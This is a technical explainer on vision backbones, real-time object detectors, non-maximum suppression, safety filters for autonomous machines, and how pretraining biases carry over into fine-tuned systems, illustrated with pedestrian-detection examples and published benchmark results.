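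CLIP learns from captions instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector and another does the same for a text. Training takes 32,768 pairs at a time and rewards the networks for matching each image to its own text. For image i, with image vector u and text vectors v, the error is:

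$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the scores separate. A matching term does the same for each text.

A caption such as "a woman pushing a bicycle across a street" describes more of an image than any class name. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing them with class names, and in this way it matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any ImageNet training images. But captions rarely mention exact positions or small things in the background, so CLIP's training does little to reward encoding them. Recent models of this kind still have this problem. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) introduced a test of small details in large photographs, and every model tested scored within 10 percentage points of chance when given the full image.

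The DINO series needs neither labels nor captions. It trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, on different crops of the same image. For *DINOv3*, Meta used two large crops and eight small ones. Each copy outputs probabilities over a long list of categories that have no names and that emerge during training. The student's error is lowest when its probabilities for one crop match the teacher's for another:

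$$L=-\sum_k p^{\text{teacher}}_k \log p^{\text{student}}_k$$

If the small crop shows only a wheel and the large one shows a cyclist in traffic, the student has to learn to associate such wheels with such scenes. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, which makes it a steadier target. Other loss terms prevent the two copies from producing the same output for every image. Another part of the training teaches the student to match the teacher's features patch by patch, which makes individual patches useful to a detector.

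Long training caused a problem. After about 200,000 steps, the network continued to improve at classifying whole images but became worse at labelling individual pixels, because unrelated patches were getting similar features. Meta's fix, Gram anchoring, compares the student with an earlier version of the teacher. If X is a matrix with one row of normalised features per patch, then XXᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of patches. The extra term penalises differences between the two tables of similarities:

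$$L_{\text{Gram}}=\left\|X_{\text{student}}X_{\text{student}}^{\top}-X_{\text{earlier}}X_{\text{earlier}}^{\top}\right\|^2$$

The features can still change, as long as patches that were alike remain alike. In one experiment, this constraint raised the score on a pixel-labelling benchmark from 50.3 to 55.7 and left ImageNet accuracy at about 88%.

Meta compared frozen backbones on two driving datasets by training only one simple layer on top of each backbone. It used Cityscapes to measure how well the system labels every pixel of a street scene, and KITTI to measure errors in estimated distance.

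| Backbone | Pretraining | Cityscapes (higher is better) | KITTI error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | images and text | 61.1 | 4.12 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and text | 64.8 | 3.27 |
| Web-DINO | images only | 68.3 | 3.16 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 75.6 | 2.62 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 81.1 | 2.35 |

These results fit the idea that training on captions does little to reward spatial detail. But the kind of pretraining can't fully explain them, because Web-DINO is about as large as DINOv3, also learned from images alone, and did much worse. The choice of training images may matter too. DINOv3's training set included Mapillary, a public collection of street photographs, which could have helped it on both driving datasets.

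Most of the other images came from public Instagram posts, from which Meta selected about 1.7 billion for the largest part of the training set. However, a tenth of the training steps used only ImageNet. Products built on DINOv3 and ResNet-50 may therefore share training images even if their architectures and weights differ. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026), a paper from November, describes DINOv3 as the latest in the series.

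### Freezing, fine-tuning and distillation

After choosing a backbone, a developer can freeze, fine-tune or distil it. These options leave very different amounts of the original network in the product.

Freezing the backbone keeps its weights as published, and the developer trains only the new layers on top. Anyone with the published and deployed weight files can confirm that the backbone is unchanged. A frozen backbone can also serve several tasks, because the system can compute the features once and pass them to several heads. However, the new layers can't recover information that the features lack.

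A frozen backbone also keeps any unwanted patterns in its features. According to *Lens* (2026), a paper on searching satellite images, Cuttano and colleagues found that DINOv3's patch features partly depend on where a patch is in the image. Two patches from the same corner of different images can therefore have similar features even when they show different things. Removing this effect improved the matching of object parts between images by 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points, but a developer has to know about the problem to correct it.

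In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used frozen backbones, including CLIP and DINOv2, to flag unfamiliar camera images. In the simplest version, the software averages the feature vectors of all the training images and stores the result. It then measures the angle between this average and the feature vector of each new image. A large angle suggests something unfamiliar, such as fog. The stored average is valid only while the backbone's weights stay the same.

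In fine-tuning, the developer replaces the final layer, so the architecture stays almost the same. How much the weights change depends on the number of images, the number of steps and the size of each step. Developers can also hold part of the network fixed. When He and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for object detection, they froze the layers that rescale each channel, mainly to save memory. A fine-tuned backbone's weights can therefore be nearly identical to the published ones or very different. Finding out whether the published backbone's flaws remain requires separate tests.

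Distillation trains a new, usually smaller network to imitate the outputs of the original. Meta made its smaller DINOv3 backbones this way, keeping the largest model fixed as the teacher and training a family of students. The smallest transformer student has 21 million weights, and one with 300 million came close to the teacher on many tasks. A student approximates the teacher's behaviour but contains none of its weights, so comparing the two files would not reveal the connection. The student can even have a different architecture, as Meta's ConvNeXt versions do.

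| Reuse | Architecture | Weights | What remains of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | same | identical | all of the backbone |
| Fine-tuned | same except for the final layers | start as published, then change | a starting point, with an influence that varies |
| Distilled | may differ | new | features that resemble the original's |

Developers can also combine distillation and fine-tuning. The DINOv3 backbone that Gharbage and colleagues fine-tuned for industrial inspection had already been distilled from another network, so a factory using the fine-tuned model would be relying on a network two steps removed from the original.

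### Frozen, fine-tuned and new backbones in a safety filter

The study of safety filters by Tabbara and colleagues compared frozen, fine-tuned and newly trained backbones on the same control tasks. Their filter estimates how close a machine will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For a state s this value is:

$$V(s)=\min\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$$

Here h(s) is the current safety margin, which is negative in a collision, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. If a car is two metres from a wall, h(s) = 2. But if even the hardest braking leads to a state with a value of −0.5, then V(s) is also −0.5 and the crash is unavoidable. The filter has to act before V(s) becomes negative. It estimates V from the backbone's features and, in some tasks, readings such as the machine's speed. When the estimate falls too low, it replaces the planned action with the safest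 one.

The team ran each filter in 50 simulated episodes per task. A humanoid robot had to put an apple into a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. A simple car filmed from above had to avoid two obstacles, and another car with an on-board camera had to reach a goal among hazards. The table shows the average number of time steps per episode spent in a failure state, with the share of episodes that reached the goal in brackets. The DINOv2 rows use only the class token.

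| Backbone in the filter | Robot and bowl | Car seen from above | Car with on-board camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.0 (36%) | 8.2 (98%) | 61.1 (100%) |
| ResNet-50, frozen | 5.4 (32%) | 8.8 (98%) | 54.8 (42%) |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 5.3 (32%) | 5.5 (98%) | 19.7 (20%) |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.3 (34%) | 5.0 (98%) | 48.6 (44%) |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 0.4 (44%) | 0.6 (98%) | 30.7 (26%) |
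| Trained from scratch | 2.8 (2%) | 6.0 (98%) | 36.0 (28%) |

With a frozen ResNet-50, the filter did slightly worse than no filter on two of the three tasks. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the filter clearly did not help on those two tasks. Fine-tuning reduced failures in 16 of the 18 comparisons across all backbones. With DINOv2 on the car seen from above, fine-tuning cut failures from 5.0 to 0.6.

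A low failure rate can be misleading, because a filter can prevent failures by making a machine too cautious to be useful. With the on-board camera, fine-tuning made most filters so cautious that the car reached its goal less often. On the bowl task, the filter trained from scratch had fairly few failures, but the robot almost never finished the job.

Fine-tuning also meant replacing the separate model that the team had trained for each backbone to predict how its features would change after an action. The old model no longer worked once fine-tuning had changed the features, and training a new one took one or two days. A company that fine-tunes a shared backbone would face the same problem with any other component that relies on the old features.

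When the team gave the filter all of frozen DINOv2's patch features instead of the class token, failures on the car seen from above rose from 5.0 to 9.8, even though the weights were identical. The researchers suspect that the much longer input made the value harder to learn.

The study's most realistic task, following another car through a virtual town, tested only whether a classifier could recognise collisions. In the other three tasks, accuracy at recognising danger poorly predicted success at avoiding it. DINOv2's patch features gave some of the best danger classifiers on those tasks, but the filters built on them never had the fewest failures when they relied on the learned value alone.

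## How real-time detectors find objects

A braking system needs a list of objects, but a backbone produces only feature maps. The detector has to turn these maps into boxes before the next image arrives, even though the number of objects isn't known in advance. Most detectors generate far more boxes than there are objects, then reduce them to one per object. Either step can cause the detector to miss a pedestrian, even when the features are good.

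### From two stages to one

Faster R-CNN, which Microsoft researchers published in 2015, works in two stages. First, a small network runs over the feature map and proposes boxes that might contain an object of any class. Then, for each of the best few hundred proposals, the detector cuts the matching region out of the feature map and resizes it to a small fixed grid, and more layers classify the region and correct its box. The second stage helps accuracy but takes time because the detector repeats it for every proposal.

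One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes across the whole image at once. The best known are the YOLO detectors, which began with a 2015 design by Joseph Redmon and colleagues. That design divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and the cell containing an object's centre predicted that object's box. Each cell could predict only one class, so if a dog and a child had their centres in the same cell, the network could not detect both.

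The name YOLO now covers many designs. Redmon's series ended with version 3 in 2018, and several unrelated groups have since released detectors under the same name. The version numbers don't form a single line of development, so two suppliers who both use YOLO may have different architectures and weights.

### What a YOLO network predicts

YOLO26, which Ultralytics released in January 2026, is a good example of a current design. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a network that makes predictions on three feature maps. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, these maps have 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 positions, spaced 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. Each of the 8,400 positions always outputs one candidate box.

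At each position, the network outputs four distances, from the position's centre to the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box. It also outputs a score between 0 and 1 for every class. With COCO's 80 classes, that is 84 numbers per position and about 700,000 for the whole image. For column i and row j of a grid with spacing s, the left and right edges of the box are:

$$x_{\text{left}}=s\,(i+0.5-l)\qquad x_{\text{right}}=s\,(i+0.5+r)$$

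where l and r are the predicted distances, measured in cells. The top and bottom edges work the same way. Take column 50 and row 30 of the finest grid, and suppose the network predicts distances of 1.5 cells to the left, 3 up, 1 to the right and 3.5 down. The box then runs from 392 to 412 pixels across and from 220 to 272 down, which is 20 pixels wide and 52 tall. If the highest class score is 0.9 for "person", the detector has a candidate pedestrian.

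Older YOLO versions predict boxes differently. YOLOv5, the detector in SMIRK, has three preset box shapes, called anchors, at every position and predicts corrections to them, which triples the number of candidates to 25,200. YOLOv8 and several of its successors predict the distance from the centre to each edge as a set of probabilities over the whole numbers from 0 to 15 and use the average. On the coarsest grid, this limits each distance to 15 × 32 = 480 pixels, so no box can be wider than 960 pixels.

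That limit does no harm in a 640-pixel image. But a developer who switches to 1,280-pixel images to find distant people may get boxes that are too small for a lorry directly ahead. More training images would not help, because the limit comes from the architecture and its settings. YOLO26 predicts the distances directly and has no such limit.

### How training assigns objects to positions

A training image comes with reference boxes, but the labels don't specify which of the 8,400 positions should predict each one. The training software has to decide. YOLO26 uses a common rule called task-aligned learning, which first considers only the positions whose centres lie inside the reference box. It then ranks them by how well they are already doing:

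$$t=p^{\alpha}\cdot \text{IoU}^{\beta}$$

Here p is the position's current score for the correct class, and IoU is the overlap between its current box and the reference box. The exponents α and β set how much each counts. Training pushes the ten best positions, called positives, towards the correct class and box, and pushes the scores of all other positions towards zero.

Ten positives per object give the network more to learn from than one would, but they also train up to ten neighbouring positions to output nearly the same box for the same person. This normally produces duplicate boxes, which the detector needs another step to remove.

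### A pedestrian at 100 metres

The rule has a worse side effect for small objects. The height of a person in an image, in pixels, is

$$h=\frac{f\,H}{Z}$$

where H is the person's real height, Z is the distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 100 metres, seen with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, is 1,200 × 1.7 / 100 = 20 pixels tall. Many systems shrink the image before detection to save time. If they shrink it threefold, for example from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, the pedestrian is about 7 pixels tall, which is less than one cell of the finest grid.

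If the pedestrian is 60 centimetres wide, her box in the shrunken image is about 2.4 pixels wide and 6.8 tall. The centres of the grid positions are 8 pixels apart in both directions, so the chance that her box contains one is roughly (2.4 / 8) × (6.8 / 8), or about one in four. Otherwise she gets no positives, and the network learns only to give low scores at the positions around her.

For YOLO26, Jocher and colleagues changed the rule so that the software treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when it selects candidate positions. The pedestrian's box becomes 16 by 16 and covers about four centres, so she always has candidates. The network still learns to predict her true box. The change makes better use of the training images but can't restore detail that the camera system has discarded, and this pedestrian covers only about 16 pixels in total.

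This matters more at higher speeds. SMIRK, which operates at up to 70 km/h, starts looking for pedestrians at 78 metres, the distance a car covers in four seconds at that speed. At 78 metres, an adult would be about 9 pixels tall in the shrunken image from this example's camera. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 144 metres in four seconds, and at that distance the adult would be less than 5 pixels tall.

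Developers can keep the full image, but it has nine times as many pixels and needs about nine times as much computation. They can also run the detector a second time on an enlarged crop of the road ahead, or add a finer feature map. Ultralytics offers a version of YOLO26 with an extra map for small objects, but publishes only its architecture. Developers therefore have to train this version themselves, and the published scores for the standard weights don't apply to it.

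### Thresholds and non-maximum suppression

After the network has run, a conventional detector still has thousands of boxes, most of them with scores close to zero. It reduces them to a final list as follows:

1. Delete every box whose confidence is below a threshold. Ultralytics' sample code uses 0.25, while SMIRK uses 0.448.
2. Among the remaining boxes of one class, keep the one with the highest confidence.
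3. Delete every other box of that class whose IoU with it is above a second threshold, often 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the boxes that are left.

Steps 2 to 4 are called non-maximum suppression (NMS). It works because two boxes that overlap heavily usually mark the same object, though they sometimes mark two different people.

NMS can delete a correct detection when one pedestrian partly hides another. For example, the network might give each pedestrian a correct box, 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with the second box 10 pixels to the right of the first. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 50 × 100 = 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the box with the lower confidence, leaving only one of the two pedestrians in the list.

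When two boxes of equal size are offset sideways by a fraction d of their width, their IoU is (1 − d) / (1 + d). This is above 0.5 when d is less than one third, or less than 20 centimetres for a box 60 centimetres wide. The detector is less likely to discard a box when the two people differ in size. If a child 1.1 metres tall and 40 centimetres wide stands directly in front of the adult, the child's box lies entirely inside the adult's, but the IoU is only 0.43, so the detector keeps both boxes.

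A threshold of 0.7 would keep the second pedestrian's box, but it would also let through more duplicates, which the system may mistake for extra people. Even at 0.5, some duplicates remain. For example, a box around a man's head and chest would survive if its IoU with his full-length box were 0.4. No threshold avoids both errors, because duplicates and real neighbours can overlap by the same amount.

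In an emergency braking system, missing one of two overlapping people often does no harm, since the car should brake for the other one anyway. It is more dangerous if the person in front stops at the kerb and the hidden one walks on into the road. The tracker then has no history for the person in the road and needs several images to build one.

NMS is also a fixed rule with no learned weights, so retraining the network on better images does not change it. Two products with unrelated networks can both lose the hidden pedestrian if they use NMS with the same threshold.

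### Detection transformers

DETR (short for "detection transformer"), which Facebook researchers published in 2020, avoids duplicate boxes through the way it is trained. It uses a fixed number of queries, 100 in the original design, instead of thousands of grid positions. Each query is a learned vector that the network turns into either one box or "no object". In each layer of the decoder, the part that produces the boxes, attention passes information from the image features to the queries. It also passes information between queries, so the network can learn not to place two queries on one person.

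During training, the software pairs each real object with exactly one query. It calculates a cost for every possible pair, which is low if the query's class and box are close to the object's, and picks the set of pairs with the lowest total:

$$\hat\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_i C\big(i,\sigma(i)\big)$$

where σ(i) is the query paired with object i. Suppose an image contains two people, Dana and Eli, and the network has three queries with these costs:

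| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Eli | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Query 1 is the closest match for both Dana and Eli. Pairing it with Dana leaves Eli with query 2, for a total of 1.0. Pairing query 1 with Eli and query 2 with Dana totals only 0.6, so the software chooses that. Query 3 has no object, so training pushes it towards "no object". Training would do the same if query 3 were a near-copy of Dana's box, so the network gradually stops producing copies.

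No later step compares the boxes, so two pedestrians whose boxes have an IoU of 0.6 can both stay on the list. The network may still miss the hidden pedestrian or occasionally report someone twice. These errors come from the learned network, so a developer can try to reduce them with more training images of crowds.

The original DETR was too slow for most live video. RT-DETR, from 2023, was the first fast version. *RT-DETRv4* (Liao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that RT-DETR saves the most computation in the encoder, the part that refines the backbone's maps. For a 640-pixel image, the three maps have 8,400 positions in total, so attention across all of them would involve about 71 million pairs. RT-DETR applies attention only to the coarsest map, which has 400 positions and so 160,000 pairs, and uses convolutions to spread the result to the finer maps. It then picks the most promising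 positions, typically 300, as starting points for its queries, which the decoder refines.

### YOLO versions without NMS

YOLOv10, released in 2024, brought one-to-one training to the YOLO family. It has two heads on the same backbone and neck. The one-to-many head trains with several positives per object, as in earlier YOLO detectors, and the one-to-one head trains with a single positive. After training, the detector can use the one-to-one head alone and skip NMS. YOLO11, released later that year by a different group, requires NMS again.

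YOLO26 has two heads as well. In YOLOv10 both heads counted equally throughout training, which Jocher and colleagues thought left the one-to-one head under-trained. For YOLO26 they combined the two errors with a weight α that falls steadily as training proceeds:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{one-to-many}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{one-to-one}}$$

The easier head therefore shapes the features early on, and the other gets more attention later.

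The one-to-one head is still slightly less accurate. According to Ultralytics, the smallest YOLO26 model scores 40.9 mAP on COCO with NMS and 40.1 without it, and the largest scores 57.5 and 56.9. This is probably partly because neighbouring positions have very similar features, which makes it hard to learn that one should score 0.9 and the next almost nothing. A fair comparison of detectors also depends on knowing which head each number belongs to. The abstract of the YOLO26 paper lists the higher scores alongside running times of 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds, but Ultralytics measured those times with the NMS-free head.

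In their June 2026 paper, Jocher and colleagues described the NMS-free head as the default. Ultralytics' documentation now lists the head with NMS as the default, because it is more accurate, and the NMS-free head as an option. *New Release*, Ultralytics' notes for version 8.4.142 of its software, describes the new setting. Programs that chose a head explicitly work as before, but a program that relied on the old default could produce different boxes after an update, even with the same weights.

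The head can also change when a developer converts the network for a particular chip. Several formats, including those for Google's Edge TPU and Qualcomm's processors, don't support the NMS-free output, so the conversion software switches to the other head and displays a warning. Two products with identical YOLO26 weights may therefore produce different results for the hidden pedestrian, and a test of the original network doesn't show how the converted one will behave in a crowd.

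YOLO26 is still the newest released model from Ultralytics, which has announced YOLO27 without a launch date. Roboflow, which offers a competing detector, describes a preview of YOLO27 in *What Is YOLO27?*. In the preview, the two small models use NMS by default and the two larger ones use queries, as DETR does. The largest has a preliminary score of 60.4 mAP. If the final release keeps this plan, engineers who choose between a small and a large YOLO27 will also be choosing between two kinds of detector that typically make different errors.

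### Real time and the slowest image

In a safety-critical system, "real time" means that the result arrives before a deadline. Papers about detectors often use the term just to mean fast, and they usually report an average time. A camera that takes 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. Suppose a detector needs 20 milliseconds on average but 60 for one image in a hundred. The average is within the limit, yet the system gets a late result about every three seconds. At 100 km/h a car travels almost a metre between images, so a single late result rarely matters, but several in a row might.

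Engineers have traditionally dealt with this by finding the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can ever take, and making sure it fits the deadline. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, argue that this has become very hard. Caches and shared memory in modern processors make running times vary, and in rare cases they are far above the average. A guaranteed limit may be so high that the system would hardly ever need that long.

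Xu and colleagues propose allowing some late results and calculating how they affect the whole machine. A rule might require at least four of every five consecutive results to be on time, which rules out two late ones in a row. Engineers then work out how far the vehicle could stray from its intended path under that rule. They also have to decide what happens when a result is late. A common choice is to repeat the last command, but if that command was to keep driving, the car will continue even when a pedestrian has just appeared.

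NMS makes the worst-case running time harder to bound, because the time it takes depends on the scene. It compares each box it keeps with every box still on the list. With ten people and ten overlapping boxes for each, simple NMS makes 540 comparisons. With a hundred people and ten boxes for each, it makes 50,400, about 93 times as many. If all 8,400 candidates passed the confidence threshold and none overlapped, it would make about 35 million.

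Ordinary street scenes stay far below that, and graphics chips can do many comparisons at once. But NMS takes longer in crowds, where a late result could do the most harm, and when a developer lowers the confidence threshold to miss fewer people. Developers can cap this time by passing only a fixed number of the highest-scoring boxes to NMS, but in a very crowded scene one of the discarded boxes might be the only one on a real person.

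DETR-style detectors and the one-to-one head of YOLO26 avoid this problem. They output a fixed number of boxes, at most 300 in YOLO26's case, so the work after the network hardly depends on the scene. The network also does nearly the same calculations for every image, though other programs on the same processor can still delay it.

Published speeds are a poor guide to the longest time a detector may take in a product. Ultralytics reports 38.9 ± 0.7 milliseconds per image for the smallest YOLO26 model on an ordinary processor and 525.8 ± 4.0 milliseconds for the largest. These figures leave out non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate detections, and don't include the slowest run. A developer has to measure the slowest run on the product's own chip, with its other programs running and with crowded scenes.

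### Detectors built on general backbones

YOLO networks usually have a backbone designed together with the rest of the detector, but some newer detectors take theirs from a general-purpose model. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (Huang, Hou et al., 2025) introduces DEIMv2, a relative of RT-DETR that comes in eight sizes. Only four of the sizes have backbones derived from DINOv3, and only two of those contain weights that Meta published.

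| DEIMv2 size | Parameters (millions) | Backbone | COCO AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50.3 | DINOv3, Meta's weights | 57.8 |
| L | 32.2 | DINOv3, Meta's weights | 56.0 |
| M | 18.1 | small network distilled from DINOv3 | 53.0 |
| S | 9.7 | small network distilled from DINOv3 | 50.9 |
| Nano | 3.6 | HGNetv2 | 43.0 |
| Pico | 1.5 | HGNetv2, cut down | 38.5 |
| Femto | 1.0 | HGNetv2, cut down | 31.0 |
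| Atto | 0.5 | HGNetv2, cut down | 23.8 |

Some versions of DEIMv2 use HGNetv2, a convolutional backbone from the Chinese company Baidu, instead of a DINOv3 backbone. A supplier's statement that a product "uses DEIMv2" therefore does not show whether the product inherits anything from DINOv3.

Because a DINOv3 transformer produces only one fairly coarse map, the team added an adapter. It takes features from three layers, resizes them to several scales and combines them with the output of a very small convolutional network that works directly on the image. The DINOv3 weights are also trained. But for the largest model, the team set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, 500 times lower for the backbone than for the rest of the network, so the backbone's weights probably stay fairly close to Meta's originals.

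DEIMv2-X scores 57.8, compared with 56.5 for its predecessor DEIM-X, which has more parameters. Almost all of the improvement is on medium and large objects. On COCO's small objects, those covering less than 32 × 32 pixels, the score rose only from 38.8 to 39.2. The S model likewise gained 4.6 points on large objects but only 1.0 on small ones.

Huang, Hou and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 captures overall meaning well but is limited in fine detail. They also changed the decoder and the training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the backbone's effect. Whatever the cause, a carmaker that switched to DEIMv2 to find pedestrians at 100 metres would have little reason to expect an improvement, since a person 20 pixels tall is well within the small category.

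RT-DETRv4 takes a different approach and uses a large general model only during training. Liao and colleagues freeze this model and run it on each training image next to the detector. An extra error term rewards the detector when its coarsest map points in the same direction as the large model's features at each position:

$$L=L_{\text{detection}}-\lambda\cdot\text{average cosine similarity}$$

The training software adjusts λ during training to keep imitation of the large model in balance with detection. The team then removes the large model, so it doesn't affect the finished detector's size or speed. The detector comes in four sizes, which range from 49.8 AP at 273 images per second to 57.0 AP at 78 images per second. As with other distilled networks, only the training records would show that the detector learned from a larger model.

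Real-time detection transformers already depended on shared backbones before DINOv3. *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design* (Huang, Kane and colleagues, 2026) reports that most use one of two families from Baidu's software collection, HGNetv2 or a modified ResNet. Baidu pretrained both on four million unlabelled images and then on ImageNet, but it has not released the unlabelled images. Outsiders can't check what those images leave out, so they can't tell whether detectors from several research groups have inherited the same gap.

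That extra pretraining helps existing designs. When Huang, Kane and colleagues replaced the backbone weights of one RT-DETRv2 model with weights pretrained on ImageNet alone, its score fell from 53.4 to 51.6. But their own detector, Le-DETR, has a new backbone pretrained only on ImageNet, and after training on COCO, the version of comparable size scored 54.3. At least on COCO, developers don't need the unreleased images to get a fast and accurate detector.

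## Weaknesses that pass from the reused network to the finished system

The inheritance claim is that a weakness in a reused network also appears in the finished system, even after a developer adapts the network to a new task. This is not obvious, because adaptation can remove a weakness, and many weaknesses would be present even without reuse.

Testing the claim takes a comparison. Suppose a detector built on public weights misses 30% of pedestrians in fog. If a version trained from scratch on the same road images misses only 10%, the public weights probably brought the weakness with them. If it also misses 30%, reuse is not the cause, and switching to another backbone for that reason would waste money. The right comparison depends on what the products share:

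| Shared part | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | a different design trained on the same images |
| Weights | the same design trained from scratch |
| Pretraining data | the same design pretrained on other images |
| Software tools | the same weights run with other software or another number format |

### Flaws in the design

The simplest inherited weaknesses come from fixed parts of a design, such as YOLOv8's limit on box width and the NMS rule that can delete the detection of a half-hidden pedestrian. Training the same design from scratch instead of using public weights doesn't remove these flaws.

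A network's learned behaviour seems to depend less on its design than on its training images. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) trained 78 networks of many designs from scratch on ImageNet, then tested them on newly collected photographs of the same classes and on sketches. Whatever the design, a network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images closely predicted its accuracy on the other images. The researchers chose distribution shifts for which this pattern holds, so it isn't a general law. Still, it means that a new architecture often won't fix a weakness that comes from the data.

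### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias in place

A bias can survive when a network is reused. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, where x₁ measures how dog-like the shape in the image is, and x₂ is 1 if the image contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise. Its score for "dog" is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Many dog pictures in the pretraining data happened to contain yellow squares, so the published weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3.

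A developer now fine-tunes the model on images without yellow squares. For each image, training changes a weight by an amount proportional to

$$(y-p)\,x_i$$

where y is the correct answer (1 for a dog, 0 otherwise), p is the model's predicted probability of a dog, and xᵢ is the input that the weight multiplies. Since x₂ is always 0, w₂ never changes. The finished model works well on the developer's test images, but if a yellow square appears in use, the score jumps by 3. A model trained from scratch would have started with w₂ close to 0 and would hardly react.

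Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. The final weights have a part that the task images fix completely and a part that the starting weights leave behind:

$$w_{\text{final}}=w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{start}}^{\perp}$$

The last term is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions along which the task images never vary. Deep networks are more complicated because their layers affect one another, but the result is still a useful guide to them. Pretraining mainly influences how a system behaves on inputs unlike the developer's own images.

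That influence can be good. If a developer has only daytime photographs, features from a broad pretraining set may help the system at night. In the team's experiments, pretrained networks performed much better on images that were upside down or had unfamiliar colour tints than networks trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on ordinary images. But pretraining gave almost no protection when the task images contained a misleading pattern, such as a tint correlated with particular classes.

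Developers can easily miss flaws inherited from a reused network. These flaws tend to show up on inputs that the developer's images don't cover, and most developers take their test images from the same collection as their training images.

### Biases from the pretraining images

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) ran the yellow-square experiment on real networks in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They pasted a square onto some of ImageNet's dog pictures, which account for 118 of its 1,000 classes, and trained one ResNet-18 on the altered dataset and another on the original. They then adapted both networks to other tasks, using images without the square. Finally, they added the square to test images and measured how often a correct answer became wrong.

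With a frozen backbone, the square consistently caused more errors in the networks that had learned from the altered dog pictures. Fine-tuning every layer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Surprisingly, the number of altered pictures made no clear difference, and a small fraction of ImageNet was enough to produce the effect. The result for full fine-tuning may depend on the architecture, though, since all the others the team tried were more resistant than ResNet-18.

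The team also tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to images of every class in the new task. This worked when they fine-tuned all the layers, but part of the bias remained when they froze the backbone.

Yellow squares are artificial, so Salman and colleagues also tested more natural patterns. In one experiment, they pretrained a network on pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none of which included people. The finished network was still more likely to classify a picture as a dog when a person was present. In another experiment, the pretraining faces included 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of young and old women, the network still tended to classify men as old.

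In the experiment closest to everyday reuse, the team did not tamper with the network or its training data. They took a network pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, which has a class for chain-link fences, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. When they laid a chain-link pattern over the test pictures, the network's predictions shifted heavily towards one class. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not react this way. The fine-tuned network had clearly inherited the weakness from pretraining, and kept it after fine-tuning on 50,000 images, far more than many industrial projects have. The experiment did not measure how often such patterns cause errors in practice.

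### How much better task images can repair

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) asked how hard it is to remove an inherited bias. They pretrained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women, then fine-tuned all its layers on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other features of a face. For seven features, the finished network was no more biased than networks with less biased pretraining. For the other four, including earrings and bags under the eyes, the bias carried over.

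The finished system was more likely to inherit bias when the feature was hard to see, when it was strongly linked to gender in the fine-tuning images, and when there were few of those images. With about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags, the choice of pretrained network no longer mattered. A network trained from scratch was less biased but also much less accurate when images were scarce.

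Changing the mix of fine-tuning images helped a lot. The table shows results for a network pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned to recognise eye bags. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The gap is the difference in false alarm rates between women and men, where 0 means the rates are equal. In the test images, 20% of the faces with eye bags belonged to women.

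| Women's share of fine-tuning faces with eye bags | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The best training mix was therefore different from the mix the network would meet in use, which many engineers would find counterintuitive.

The same approach worked for objects that were mostly missing from the pretraining images. ImageNet's photographs come mostly from richer countries. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned an ImageNet network on 128 images to recognise household objects around the world. When 10% of these images came from a geographically diverse collection, the network's accuracy on that collection was 8.4%, while a backbone pretrained on more diverse images reached 13.1%. When they raised the diverse share to 20%, adding about 13 diverse images, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%. Accuracy was low throughout, but for this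 task a few well-chosen images improved it more than changing the backbone did.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues similarly found that a pretrained network classified hair colour more robustly after fine-tuning on only 64 carefully balanced faces than after fine-tuning on all of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender.

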